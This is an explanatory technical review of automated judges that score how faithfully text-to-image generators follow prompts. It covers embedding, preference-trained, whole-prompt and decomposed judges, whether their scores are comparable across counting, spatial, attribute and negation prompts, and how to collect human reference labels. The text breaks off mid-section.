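# Do automated faithfulness judges measure the same thing for every type of prompt?

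## What faithfulness judges do and when their scores are comparable

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written description, called the prompt, into an image. Many generators start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different image with each random seed, and some of these images omit part of what the prompt requires or get it wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an image shows everything its prompt requires and nothing it excludes, regardless of beauty. A faithfulness judge is a model or procedure that takes a prompt and an image and scores the image's faithfulness.

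Human judgment remains the reference for faithfulness, but people cannot score images at the scale required. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used 23,226 human annotations to check eight generators on GenEval's 553 short prompts. Training a generator takes far more scores. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) examines Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates 24 images for each prompt and scores every one. Its GenEval training set has 33,199 distinct prompts, so one pass over it takes almost 800,000 scores.

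*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists four uses for the same scores: filtering training data, evaluating generators, supplying the training signal and screening finished images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems that use a score to steer a generator's output. ImageSelect makes several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, while DPOK updates the generator itself so that its images score higher. A judge used in either way is a reward model. The same scoring procedure can also be used for both training and evaluation. Flow-GRPO, for example, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's scoring procedure and raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95.

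How much a judge has to get right depends on what its scores are used for. It has to get little right to pick the best of sixteen images for one prompt, but much more to support a claim that a generator is worse at counting than at colours.

### Faithfulness as a construct

In testing, a "construct" is the property that a score should reflect, such as reading ability. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes the usual sequence: define the construct, build an instrument whose items probe it, and turn the responses into a score. Construct validity is the extent to which that score reflects the construct and not something else.

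A good correlation with human ratings is not enough to show that a judge measures faithfulness. In *What makes a good metric?*, Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024) tested four judges whose developers had all reported such correlations. They checked whether each judge responded to the text, responded to the image, and avoided known shortcuts. None met all three requirements. Three of the judges ask a model questions about the image, and by design the correct answer is usually "yes" or the first option. Models that answer questions about images already favour those answers. Ross and colleagues point out that a few lines of code that always print "yes" could therefore get a high score without processing any image.

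A judge can be consistent and still miss changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that judges of text scored 0.945 for holding steady under irrelevant changes but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones.

The definition of faithfulness has to be exact enough to settle disputes, and each of the four main prompt types raises its own.

- Counting prompts ask for a number of objects, as in "five birds on a branch". The dispute is over extras. GenEval's official rule accepts the requested number or more. When Zhang and Liu required the exact number, the untrained generator's score on the same images fell from 0.64 to 0.51. A sixth bird counts as an error here.
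- Spatial relation prompts ask for an arrangement, as in "a cup left of an umbrella". Both objects have to appear, and in the right places.
- Attribute binding prompts attach properties to particular objects, as in "a brown dog and a black cat". A black dog beside a brown cat has all the right ingredients and still fails.
- Negation prompts name something to leave out, as in "a non-red cup". Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, require the cup itself to be there, since otherwise a generator could pass by drawing no cup at all.

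Many prompts mix these demands. The GenEval 2 prompt "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" contains two counts, two attributes and a relation. Keeping beauty out of the judgment takes deliberate effort. Kamath and colleagues asked their annotators about image quality in a separate question, to help them separate it from how well the image matched the prompt.

### A weak generator or a biased judge

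Suppose a generator's images average 0.74 on colour prompts and 0.50 on counting prompts. The natural explanation is that the generator is bad at counting, but the judge may instead give lower scores to counting images that are just as faithful. The invented figures below are consistent with both explanations.

| | Prompt type | Faithful images per 100 | Mean score of faithful images | Mean score of unfaithful images | Average score |
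|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: weak generator | Colour | 80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| | Counting | 50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Case B: biased judge | Colour | 80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| | Counting | 80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

You can't tell the cases apart from the last column alone, and more images would not help, because the averages would settle on the same values. The columns that differ all depend on knowing which images are faithful, which has to be established without the judge. The generator needs improving in Case A, but in Case B it counts as well as it colours, so training it more on counting would not fix the problem, which is in the judge.

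Both kinds of failure occur in practice, sometimes in the same set of prompts. Zhang and Liu found three colour prompts on which the generator scored zero before and after training. For "a purple bear", the generator drew a purple toy bear, which the judge's object detector classified as "teddy bear". When Zhang and Liu rescored the images against that class, all of them passed. For "a brown orange", the generator drew an orange-coloured orange, and of these two zeros only this one is clearly the generator's fault.

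The errors can be large enough to distort comparisons between generators. GenEval gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4%, while Kamath and colleagues' human annotators gave it 93.1%. The much older Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 44.8% from GenEval and 42.5% from the annotators. The gap between the two generators was therefore about 31 points on GenEval, compared with about 51 in the human ratings.

*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering generators, also reports an audit of 227 of its own images that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them met the requirements, and the disagreements included counting, position and colour. The audit supports the same conclusion as the human study, but it is weaker evidence because it compares one model with another.

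Ross and colleagues found that judges that work by asking and answering questions tend to give lower scores to longer and more complex prompts. They name three possible causes: the generator, the language model that writes the questions, and the model that answers them.

### Three conditions for comparable scores

Measurement invariance is the condition that equally faithful images get the same expected score whatever the prompt type. Weaker versions of it are enough for some purposes. Write *f* for the faithfulness of an image, from 0 to 1, and *t* for the prompt type. The expected score is the average over many images with the same *f* and *t*, and a straight line is a serviceable approximation to it:

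expected score = *a*ₜ + *b*ₜ · *f*

Here *a*ₜ is the score of a wholly unfaithful image of type *t*, and *b*ₜ is how much the score rises as faithfulness goes from 0 to 1. Each condition includes the one above it.

| Condition | What has to hold | In symbols | Uses that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Within each type, the score rises with faithfulness | *b*ₜ > 0 | Choosing among images for one prompt |
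| Equal rates | The score rises at the same rate in every type | *b*ₜ = *b* | Comparing improvement on counting with improvement on colours; ranking generators by their average on one fixed mix of prompts |
| Equal scores | Equal faithfulness gets equal scores in every type | *b*ₜ = *b* and *a*ₜ = *a* | Comparing a generator's counting with its colours; averaging rewards over mixed prompts and reading the result as a level of faithfulness |

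The judge in Case B meets the ordering condition but fails the other two. A faithful image scores 0.80 higher than an unfaithful one on colours, but only 0.50 higher on counts.

Survey researchers use a similar set of levels for comparing groups of people. At the middle level, metric invariance, a one-unit increase in the construct means the same in every group, according to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*. The highest level, scalar invariance, also requires equal starting points. The lowest level, configural invariance, differs somewhat from the ordering condition because it requires the same set of items to measure the construct in every group.

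A judge that ranks outputs in the right order may still score them too high or too low. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of a worker who rates five document summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or more is acceptable, and a judge that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order, but the worker accepts three and the judge accepts none. More generally, multiplying all the scores within a task by a positive number and adding a constant preserves every ranking but can shift the task's average to any value.

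Their data show that this happens in practice. Of 33 configurations of text judges, 25 agreed with workers on how to order pairs of responses at least 60% of the time, counting ties as half. Yet the judges found anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9% of responses acceptable, while the workers found 61.1% acceptable. These judges scored text, but the argument about ordering applies to any score.

Unequal rates can reverse a ranking, as the judge from Case B does with two invented generators. Generator X is faithful on 90% of colour prompts and 50% of counting prompts, and generator Y on 75% and 70%. With equal numbers of each prompt type, Y is more faithful overall, at 72.5% against 70%. But the judge gives X the higher average, 0.585 against 0.575, because its score rises less for a correct count than for a correct colour. Unequal starting points alone would not reverse the ranking, since they would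 shift both averages by the same amount.

Training can tolerate some scoring differences between prompt types that reporting cannot, at least in one common design. Flow-GRPO takes the images generated for one prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. This removes any constant that the judge adds to or subtracts from the score of every counting image, as well as any constant stretch of the scale. For example, if half the images for a prompt are faithful, the judge from Case B gives them 0.90 and the rest 0.10 on colours, or 0.60 and 0.10 on counts. Both prompts yield +1 and −1 after the adjustment. Such training still needs the ordering condition, because a prompt contributes no signal if all its images get the same score, and training pushes the generator in the wrong direction if the judge ranks them wrongly. Average reward across mixed prompts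 can be read as a level of faithfulness only if equal scores mean equal faithfulness for every prompt type.

The equal-scores condition concerns average scores, but anyone who applies a single cut-off, for instance to filter a dataset, also depends on how the scores are spread around it. In the study by Lyu and Thompson, one judge's scores averaged only 0.12 points too high on a nine-point scale, yet it overstated the share of acceptable responses by 17.3 percentage points because its scores bunched near the cut-off.

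Groups other than prompt types can also break the condition. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares training an image generator with having a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, pick the best of 16 images from an untrained generator. Three other vision-language models served as judges. All three passed a far larger share of the wrong images that the first model had picked than of the wrong images from the trained generator, so they showed a smaller advantage for training than people saw.

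### One property or several

The equal-scores condition makes sense only if "equally faithful" has a meaning across prompt types. If faithfulness is all or nothing, it has one by stipulation, since an image either meets every demand in its prompt or does not. If faithfulness comes in degrees, it is not obvious whether a picture with four birds instead of five is more or less faithful than one with the cup on the wrong side of the umbrella. Elfatairy and colleagues measure degrees of faithfulness by the fraction of elements that are correct. The GenEval reward in Flow-GRPO gives partial credit for counts but treats a relation as right or wrong. Both are conventions, and the choice of convention can make scores differ between prompt types even when the judge makes no mistakes.

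The word "faithfulness" may also cover several properties. Among the eleven generator configurations that Elfatairy and colleagues tested, FLUX.2-dev did best on prompts with one positive statement and Janus-Pro-7B did best on prompts with one negated statement. They conclude that including what a prompt asks for and leaving out what it forbids are distinct capabilities. Training also affects the prompt types differently. Zhang and Liu found that on counting prompts, one image from the trained generator did about as well as 8 from the untrained one, while on spatial relations even 128 untrained attempts did not match it.

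These findings show what generators can do. A generator can be better at some things than others even if faithfulness is a single property of images, so the question needs evidence from labels. People could rate images made from mixed prompts twice, once element by element and once as a whole. A single scale would be defensible if the overall rating followed from the element verdicts in the same way for counts, relations, attributes and absences, but not if, for example, a wrong colour lowered the overall rating more than a wrong count did.

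Correlations between judges offer a second test. A judge's counting scores should correlate more strongly with the counting scores of a very different judge than with its own colour scores. Similar judges are of little use for this test because they may share biases. Ross and colleagues found that the three question-based judges correlate strongly with one another, but this could be because they all measure faithfulness or because they all tend to answer "yes". Until better evidence exists, separate scores for each prompt type are safer than one average.

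Anyone deciding whether to trust a judge can start with how it computes its score, which suggests where it will fail. They can then collect human labels for every prompt type, because without them Case A and Case B look alike. With these labels, they can compare the judge's agreement with people across prompt types, and then test for differential item functioning (DIF), a difference in scores between groups that remains after matching cases on the property being measured. That test covers only the groups someone thought to define, so the next step is to search for other subgroups where the judge fails. The checks need repeating when the generator changes or starts training on the judge's score. A judge that fails them needs to be repaired, replaced or used for a narrower task.

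## How each kind of judge computes a score

Suppose a generator receives the prompt "three red cups to the left of a bowl" and draws three red cups to the right of a bowl. The objects, count and colour are right, but the relation is wrong. The invented numbers below show how four judges could score this image.

| Judge | What it computes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Similarity between one vector for the prompt and one for the image (cosine 0.28) | 0.70 |
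| VQAScore | Probability of "Yes" to one question about the whole prompt | 0.35 |
| DSG | Share of "yes" answers to five questions (four yes, one no) | 0.80 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | Average of five answer probabilities (0.95 four times, 0.10 once) | 0.78 |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | The same five probabilities, multiplied and rooted | 0.61 |

Each score is correct given its formula, but the judges compute different things and discard information at different points, so the same score means different things depending on the judge.

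### Embedding judges

CLIPScore is the oldest of the four judges. Hessel and colleagues (2021) designed it to grade captions written for photographs, and researchers later used it to grade images made from prompts. It is an embedding judge, meaning it compares a vector (a list of numbers) for the text with one for the image. Both vectors come from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. In the version Hessel and colleagues used, each vector has 512 numbers.

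CLIP learns from batches of matching pairs. Write *c*ⱼ for the vector of caption *j* and *v*ᵢ for the vector of image *i*. The loss for image *i*, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log [ exp(cos(*c*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) / *τ*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(cos(*c*ⱼ, *v*ᵢ) / *τ*) ]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, *τ* is a scale that CLIP also learns, and the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. A second loss does the same for each caption over all the images. The loss is lower when an image is closer to its own caption than to the others. It sets no target for the cosine, so a good match need not have a cosine near 1.

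CLIPScore rescales this cosine:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(*c*, *v*), 0)

Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine, and most values lay between about 0 and 0.4, so they chose to multiply by 2.5 to stretch that range to roughly 0 to 1. Scores can still exceed 1. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes that the formula allows values up to 2.5. Some researchers leave out the multiplication. According to *Faster Diffusion* (2023), this is why some papers report CLIPScores around 0.75 and others around 0.3 for essentially the same result.

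Information is lost early, when each network compresses its input into a single vector. The image network runs without the prompt, so it cannot focus on which side of the bowl the cups are on. Training does little to make it encode such details, because the other captions in a batch mostly describe different scenes and recognising the objects is usually enough to find the right one. An AIhub article by VQAScore's developers also traces the problem to CLIP's training, noting that CLIP can confuse "The moon is over the cow" with "The cow is over the moon".

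CLIPScore does much better when the objects differ. Hessel and colleagues tested it on captions with one noun swapped for a wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and it scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time. The score should therefore drop if the generator draws plates instead of cups. But putting the cups on the correct side of the bowl might raise it only from 0.70 to 0.71.

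A CLIPScore of 0.7 means that the cosine was 0.28, not that 70% of the prompt is in the image. Whether a score is good also depends on the kind of picture. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but high for pixel art. The equal-scores condition can therefore fail between visual styles even without a difference in prompt type. CLIPScore's main attraction is that it takes little compute. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card.

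### Judges trained on people's preferences

In 2023, several teams trained judges on people's choices between generated images. What such a judge measures depends on what people had to compare.

In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators ranked four to nine images for each prompt. They first rated each image on how well it matched the text, on fidelity (whether it was realistic, well formed and pleasing) and on harmlessness. They were told that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than matching the text. An image that matched the text better was to rank higher only if its match was clearly better and it fell only slightly short on fidelity and harmlessness. In two months, they produced 136,892 compared pairs for 8,878 prompts.

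PickScore was trained on less controlled comparisons. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application where users wrote their own prompts, saw two images and chose the one they preferred or declared a tie. The application replaced each rejected image with a new one. Users could apply any criterion, so an image could lose because it lacked something they had pictured but not mentioned in the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned a larger version of CLIP by continuing its training on 583,747 of these comparisons. They observed that PickScore often chose more attractive images than CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness.

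The Human Preference Score (HPS) is also the output of a fine-tuned version of CLIP. *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024) describes the model as a classifier that Wu and colleagues trained in 2023 on a large set of images chosen by people.

ImageReward and PickScore turn choices into scores in essentially the same way. If people preferred image A to image B for a prompt, the loss is

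loss = −log *σ*(*s*(A) − *s*(B)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *s* is the judge's score. The loss falls as the preferred image's score rises above the other's. For ties, PickScore's loss pulls the two scores together. Both images in a pair come from the same prompt, so adding a constant to the score of every image made from a counting prompt would leave the loss unchanged. Training therefore does nothing to enforce the equal-scores condition.

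ImageReward's scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The averages that Xu and colleagues report for six generators run from −1.24 to 0.54. A single score of 0.7 therefore has no fixed meaning. But if two images from the same prompt have scores 0.7 apart, the gap predicts that people would prefer the higher-scoring image about 67% of the time, since *σ*(0.7) ≈ 0.67.

Important information is lost before training starts, when a person combines faithfulness, beauty and other considerations into one choice. The judge cannot separate them afterwards. It may score an attractive picture with the cups on the wrong side above a clumsy one with the cups in the right place. That score could correctly predict people's preferences and still be wrong about faithfulness. These judges are cheap to run because they use small models, and most of the expense is in collecting the comparisons.

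### One question about the whole prompt

VQAScore, which Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, uses a vision-language model as its backbone, the model that answers a judge's questions. It is a whole-prompt judge, since it asks a single question about the full prompt. For the cups, the question is: Does this figure show "three red cups to the left of a bowl"? Please answer yes or no. The score is

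VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write next. VQAScore uses the probability of "Yes" as its score. In the invented example, the backbone gives "Yes" 0.35, "No" 0.62 and everything else 0.03, so the score is 0.35.

One network now processes the words and the image together, so it can compare the cups with the bowl before it produces a single number. Lin and colleagues built their own backbone, CLIP-FlanT5, to take further advantage of this. In many vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5, the image comes before the question, so the question cannot affect how the model processes the image. In CLIP-FlanT5, the image and the question can each affect how the model processes the other.

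They also had a reason to use the probability of "Yes" instead of the written answer. Their tests included Winoground, a benchmark of paired captions that use the same words in a different order. They report that LLaVA-1.5 tended to answer "Yes" to 80% of the Winoground questions whose correct answer was "No". A judge that used only the written answer would give all of those images full marks. The probability of "Yes" can still be lower for the wrong image than for the right one, even when the model would write "Yes" for both.

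The final probability does not show which part of the prompt lowered it. A score of 0.35 could come from a wrong relation or from doubt about the number of cups. A score of 0.7 means that the backbone put 70% of its probability on "Yes", not that 70% of the elements are right. Human labels would be needed to establish, separately for each prompt type, whether 70% of images with that score are faithful. The wording of the question can also shift the probability. Kamath and colleagues ask about an "image" instead of a "figure" and request a one-word answer, so their VQAScores may differ from those of Lin and colleagues even on the same backbone.

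A 0.7 from VQAScore also can't be compared with a 0.7 from an embedding judge. When Kasaei and colleagues plotted the scores of twelve metrics on one collection of images, CLIPScore and HPS scores clustered between about 0.25 and 0.5, while VQAScore, TIFA and DSG scores clustered near 1. On those images, 0.7 would have been exceptionally high for CLIPScore but unremarkable for VQAScore. The clustering near 1 also makes it hard to tell good images from very good ones.

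### Separate questions about each part

A decomposed judge splits the prompt into questions, answers each from the image and combines the answers. The first well-known one was TIFA, from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, originally GPT-3, picks out the elements of the prompt and sorts them into twelve categories, such as colour, counting and spatial.
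2. It writes two questions for each element, together with the answer choices and the expected answer. For "three" in "A photo of three dogs", one question is whether there are three dogs and the other is how many there are, with choices from 1 to 4.
3. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and TIFA drops those on which the two models disagree.
4. The backbone answers the remaining questions from the image.

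With *N* questions, the score is the fraction answered as expected:

TIFA = (number of answers that match) / *N*

A TIFA score of 0.7 means that 7 in 10 answers matched. It doesn't necessarily mean that 7 in 10 elements are right, because some elements may get more questions than others. Cho and colleagues had experts inspect the questions for 30 prompts, and only 65.4% of TIFA's questions were unique. If three questions concern the cups and one concerns their position, a misplaced cup lowers the score less than a missing one. An element's weight depends on how many questions the question writer produces about it, and no one sets these weights deliberately.

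Cho and colleagues designed DSG, short for Davidsonian Scene Graph, to fix this and another fault. Backbones sometimes deny that an image contains a motorcycle and then confirm that the motorcycle is blue. DSG breaks the prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false, writes one yes/no question for each, and records which questions depend on which. The example prompt gives five:

| Question | Asked only if the answer is "yes" to |
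|---|---|
| 1. Are there cups? | |
| 2. Is there a bowl? | |
| 3. Are the cups red? | Question 1 |
| 4. Are there three cups? | Question 1 |
| 5. Are the cups to the left of the bowl? | Questions 1 and 2 |

On the image with the cups on the right, a perfect backbone answers "yes" four times and "no" once, which gives a score of 0.80. In the same expert check, 97.5% of DSG's questions were unique.

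A DSG score depends on how skipped questions are counted. Suppose the generator draws only a bowl. Question 1 gets a "no", question 2 gets a "yes", and DSG skips the other three. The score is 1/5 = 0.20 if skipped questions count as failures, but 1/2 = 0.50 if they are left out of the average. Comparing DSG scores from two sources therefore requires checking that both used the same rule. DSG also counts "yes" as the correct answer to every question, which causes problems with negation.

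Splitting the prompt can itself lose information. In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) used a current model to rebuild DSG's method of extracting statements and applied it to the captions in Winoground. For 12.9% of the caption pairs, it produced identical questions for both captions despite their different meanings, so no backbone could tell them apart. When the model wrote questions directly from the captions, the questions were identical for only 0.5% of pairs. Lin and colleagues had found a related weakness. For a prompt about someone talking angrily on the phone while another person sits happily, DSG asked "is the someone talking angrily?".

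TIFA and DSG also lose information by rounding each answer. If the backbone gives a 51% probability that the cups are red, the answer counts as a full "yes", just as it would at 99%. Ramos and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same questions with rounded answers and with probabilities. On Winoground's strict measure, which requires matching both images and both captions correctly, rounding cut accuracy from 64.8% to 48.5%.

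Soft-TIFA keeps the probabilities. Kamath and colleagues introduced it in December 2025 together with GenEval 2, whose prompts they assembled from templates. The same templates supply one question for each "atom" of the prompt, meaning an object, an attribute, a count or a relation, so no language model has to write the questions. If *p*₁ to *p*_N are the backbone's probabilities for the expected answers, the two versions of the score are

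arithmetic mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_N) / *N*

geometric mean = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(1/*N*)

For the shorter prompt "three red cups" and an image with four red cups, the backbone might give 0.95 for the cups, 0.95 for the colour and 0.10 for the count. The arithmetic mean is 2.00 / 3 = 0.67, and the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.09, or 0.45. Kamath and colleagues use the arithmetic mean to estimate how many atoms are right, and the geometric mean, which a single low score lowers much more, to estimate whether the whole prompt is right. The two means agree when all the atoms score alike, so a wide gap between them is a sign that one part of the prompt has failed.

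Neither mean treats prompts of different lengths alike. In the next table one atom always scores 0.10 and all the others 0.95.

| Atoms in the prompt | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Plain product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

If the backbone's probabilities were accurate and its errors independent, the product would be the probability that every atom is correct. Taking the root stops scores from shrinking towards zero on long prompts, but the result is no longer a probability. One clear error lowers the score much more on a three-atom prompt than on a ten-atom prompt, even though both images fail their prompts. If a benchmark's counting prompts have fewer atoms than its colour prompts, this alone can make counting look worse. Comparing prompts with equal numbers of atoms, or comparing counting and colour atom scores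 directly, avoids this problem.

A geometric mean of 0.7 also can't be read as 70% of the images being right. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the geometric mean on GenEval 2 averaged 44.6%, while people found every atom correct in 31.0% of the images they checked. Part of this gap comes from the formula, which gives partial credit to an image with one wrong atom, while the human figure counts that image as wrong. The arithmetic mean was closer to the share of atoms that people judged correct, at 82.8% compared with 84.4%.

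Averaging discards the location of the error, but storing the separate answers easily preserves it. In the bowl example, those answers show that only the relation failed, but not whether the backbone judged it correctly. Three generators scored 80 to 84% when Cho and colleagues used the vision-language model PaLI to answer DSG's questions, but 59 to 66% when people answered the same questions.

### Written grades and evaluators trained on ratings

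A simpler approach is to show a capable vision-language model the prompt and the image and ask it to write a grade. Lin and colleagues describe two early examples, VIEScore and GPT4V-Eval, which both prompt OpenAI's GPT-4V. Many later benchmarks used its successor, GPT-4o, the same way.

This kind of judge loses information when the model gives only one number. A model might assign a probability of 0.45 to a grade of 7 out of 10, 0.40 to a grade of 4, and the rest to other grades. It will usually write 7, which hides the fact that 4 was almost as likely. If the model's provider reveals the probabilities, averaging the grades weighted by them avoids this loss. The meaning of a 7 also depends on the instructions. It could stand for one serious error or several small ones, and a model may well apply the scale differently to a miscount and a misplaced cup unless the instructions cover both. Kamath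 and colleagues warn against closed models and recommend strong open ones, because a provider can change or withdraw a closed model, after which no one can reproduce the old scores.

Other evaluators are vision-language models that learn their scoring scale through fine-tuning on human ratings or on a larger model's judgments. Ramos and colleagues compare several, including T2I-Eval, built on MiniCPM-V, and FGA-BLIP2, built on BLIP-2. The strongest in their comparison is DynEval, a decomposed judge fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL-4B.

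A score from such an evaluator predicts a rating. If its developers rescaled ratings of 1 to 5 to the range from 0 to 1, then 0.7 predicts an average rating of 3.8. Unlike the pairwise loss behind ImageReward and PickScore, training on ratings ties scores for different prompts to a common scale. However, the evaluator also learns any inconsistency in how raters used that scale, such as being more forgiving of miscounts than of wrong colours. It also depends on its backbone and training data, and moving it to a newer model means training it again.

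### Backbones and costs in late 2026

The other question-based judges can use a new backbone without any training, and researchers have changed it several times. Hu and colleagues recommended mPLUG-large for TIFA in 2023, Cho and colleagues used PaLI, and Kamath and colleagues used Qwen3-VL in 2025. The first two models are no longer current. Ramos and colleagues ran their 2026 comparison on eleven models from three current families, Qwen (versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8), InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4.

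VQAScore is a procedure that can run on different backbones, so a reported score means little unless the backbone is named. A newer backbone is not always better. At 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.8 did worse than Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 with nearly every judge. Replacing CLIP-FlanT5 with Qwen3-VL-4B raised VQAScore's correlation with human ratings on two benchmarks but lowered it on a third.

Ramos and colleagues also measured how much computation four procedures need when run with the same backbone, Qwen3.5-27B, on one NVIDIA B300 processor. The fourth is their own judge, DEPICT, which compares answers from the image with answers from the prompt alone, then averages the result with a whole-prompt score. A "pass" is one call to the model, and the figures are averages over the 1,600 prompts in the GenAI-Bench benchmark.

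| Judge | Passes for the first image | Passes for each further image from the same prompt | Seconds per image, one image per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 1 | 1 | 0.099 |
| Soft-TIFA | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0.362 |
| DSG | 9.8 | 6.8 | 0.379 |
| DEPICT | 12.9 | 6.5 | 0.492 |

DEPICT needs twice as many passes as Soft-TIFA but takes only 1.36 times as long. Writing the questions takes most of the time, since the model writes whole sentences for them but only a single word for each answer. Soft-TIFA needed a question writer here because GenAI-Bench has no templates, but it would skip that step on GenEval 2. The comparison did not time CLIPScore. At the 2021 rate of 4,000 pairs a minute, on much weaker hardware, it would take 0.015 seconds per image.

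These differences are negligible for a benchmark of a few hundred images, but not for training. One pass over Flow-GRPO's training set requires almost 800,000 scores, which at the measured speeds would take about 22 hours on one processor with VQAScore and 80 hours with Soft-TIFA. The Soft-TIFA figure is an overestimate, because the judge can write its questions once per prompt and reuse them for all 24 images.

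## Getting a trustworthy human reference for each prompt type

To check a judge, you need a set of images that people have marked as faithful or unfaithful without seeing the judge's scores. The annotators can answer four kinds of question. The table shows how they might respond for the prompt "three red cups to the left of a bowl" when the cups in the image are on the right.

| Question | Likely answer | What the answers provide | Main weakness |
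|---|---|---|---|
| How well does the image match, from 1 to 5? | 4 from one person, 2 from another | Degrees of faithfulness | Each person sets their own scale |
| Does the image match the whole prompt? | No | Pass rates | The answer doesn't locate the error |
| Is each part of the prompt right? | Four yes, one no | Pass rates and the location of errors | A badly written question spoils the answer |
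| Which of two images matches better? | The one with the cups on the left | The order of two images for one prompt | Both images may be wrong |

The most useful combination for comparing prompt types is a checklist followed by a yes/no question on the whole prompt. An image passes if every part is right, so the checklist implies an overall answer, and any image where the two answers disagree should be checked again. Side-by-side choices can't replace these questions because each choice concerns a single prompt, so it can't show whether a counting image is as faithful as a colour image.

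### How the format affects agreement

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected four kinds of label for the same images. Annotators rated each image from 1 to 5, answered DSG's questions about it, marked every word of the prompt as aligned, not aligned or unsure, and compared images side by side. They were not asked a yes/no question about the whole prompt. Forty annotators spent 2,675 hours giving about 108,000 answers on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Muse and a version of Imagen. These generators are old, but the lessons about labelling still apply.

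The Gecko benchmark has two sets of 1,000 prompts. Wiles and colleagues drew the first from ten existing datasets, using automatic tags to improve its balance. They wrote most of the second with a language model, to cover 12 skills and 36 sub-skills in a controlled way. Its counting prompts range from "2 cats" to "1 baobab, 2 cats and 3 dogs".

To measure agreement between annotators, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

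*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Each range below covers the four generators or, for side-by-side choices, the six pairs of generators.

| Format | Resampled prompts | Controlled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 0.66–0.82 | 0.67–0.72 |
| DSG's questions | 0.57–0.72 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.36–0.78 | 0.56–0.59 |
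| Side by side | 0.39–0.54 | 0.49–0.60 |

Annotators generally agreed more when they answered several small questions than when they gave one overall answer. Marking the words in a prompt took only about 30 seconds longer per image than giving a rating. Ratings can also fail to record annotators' doubt. On the controlled prompts, annotators chose "unsure" for 2 to 4% of ratings, compared with 18 to 26% of word-by-word answers and 30 to 33% of answers to DSG's questions.

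Annotators can agree closely on the answers to a flawed question. For "A church without a steeple", DSG's questions included both "Does the church have a steeple?" and "Is the steeple missing?". No image can get a "yes" to both, so even unanimous annotators would give a perfect image a low score. Someone needs to review the questions before annotators use them, especially for negation prompts.

Alpha can also mislead when comparing prompt types, because it depends on the share of images that pass. Suppose two annotators disagree on 5% of images in each of two types. If half the images pass, chance disagreement is 50% and alpha is 0.90. If 95% pass, chance disagreement is 9.5% and alpha drops to 0.47, although the annotators are just as consistent. Reporting the raw disagreement rate next to alpha prevents this misreading.

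### How prompts and formats changed the results

The annotation format affected which generator looked better. On the resampled prompts, ratings and word-by-word marks put Imagen significantly below Stable Diffusion 1.5, while DSG's questions and side-by-side choices put it significantly above. On the controlled prompts, all four formats put Imagen ahead. Annotators answered "unsure" in 44% of word-by-word answers for Imagen on the resampled prompts, compared with 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. How those answers were handled may explain part of the reversal.

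The model with the highest average also differed between prompt sets. It was SDXL on the resampled prompts, in all three formats that score images one at a time, and Muse on the controlled prompts. But SDXL's lead over Muse was significant only for ratings, so most of this apparent difference could be noise.

The format also changed how hard counting looked, which matters more for comparing prompt types. Counting was among the hardest skills in the word-by-word marks and DSG's questions, but it did not stand out from many other skills in the ratings. An evaluator who collected only ratings could have missed the weakness.

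The best judge also depended on the format. In the next table, correlations are Spearman (rank-order) correlations with human ratings, and accuracies are the share of side-by-side comparisons the judge got right. The last row shows a decomposed judge, also called Gecko, that Wiles and colleagues built by improving TIFA's questions and using answer probabilities.

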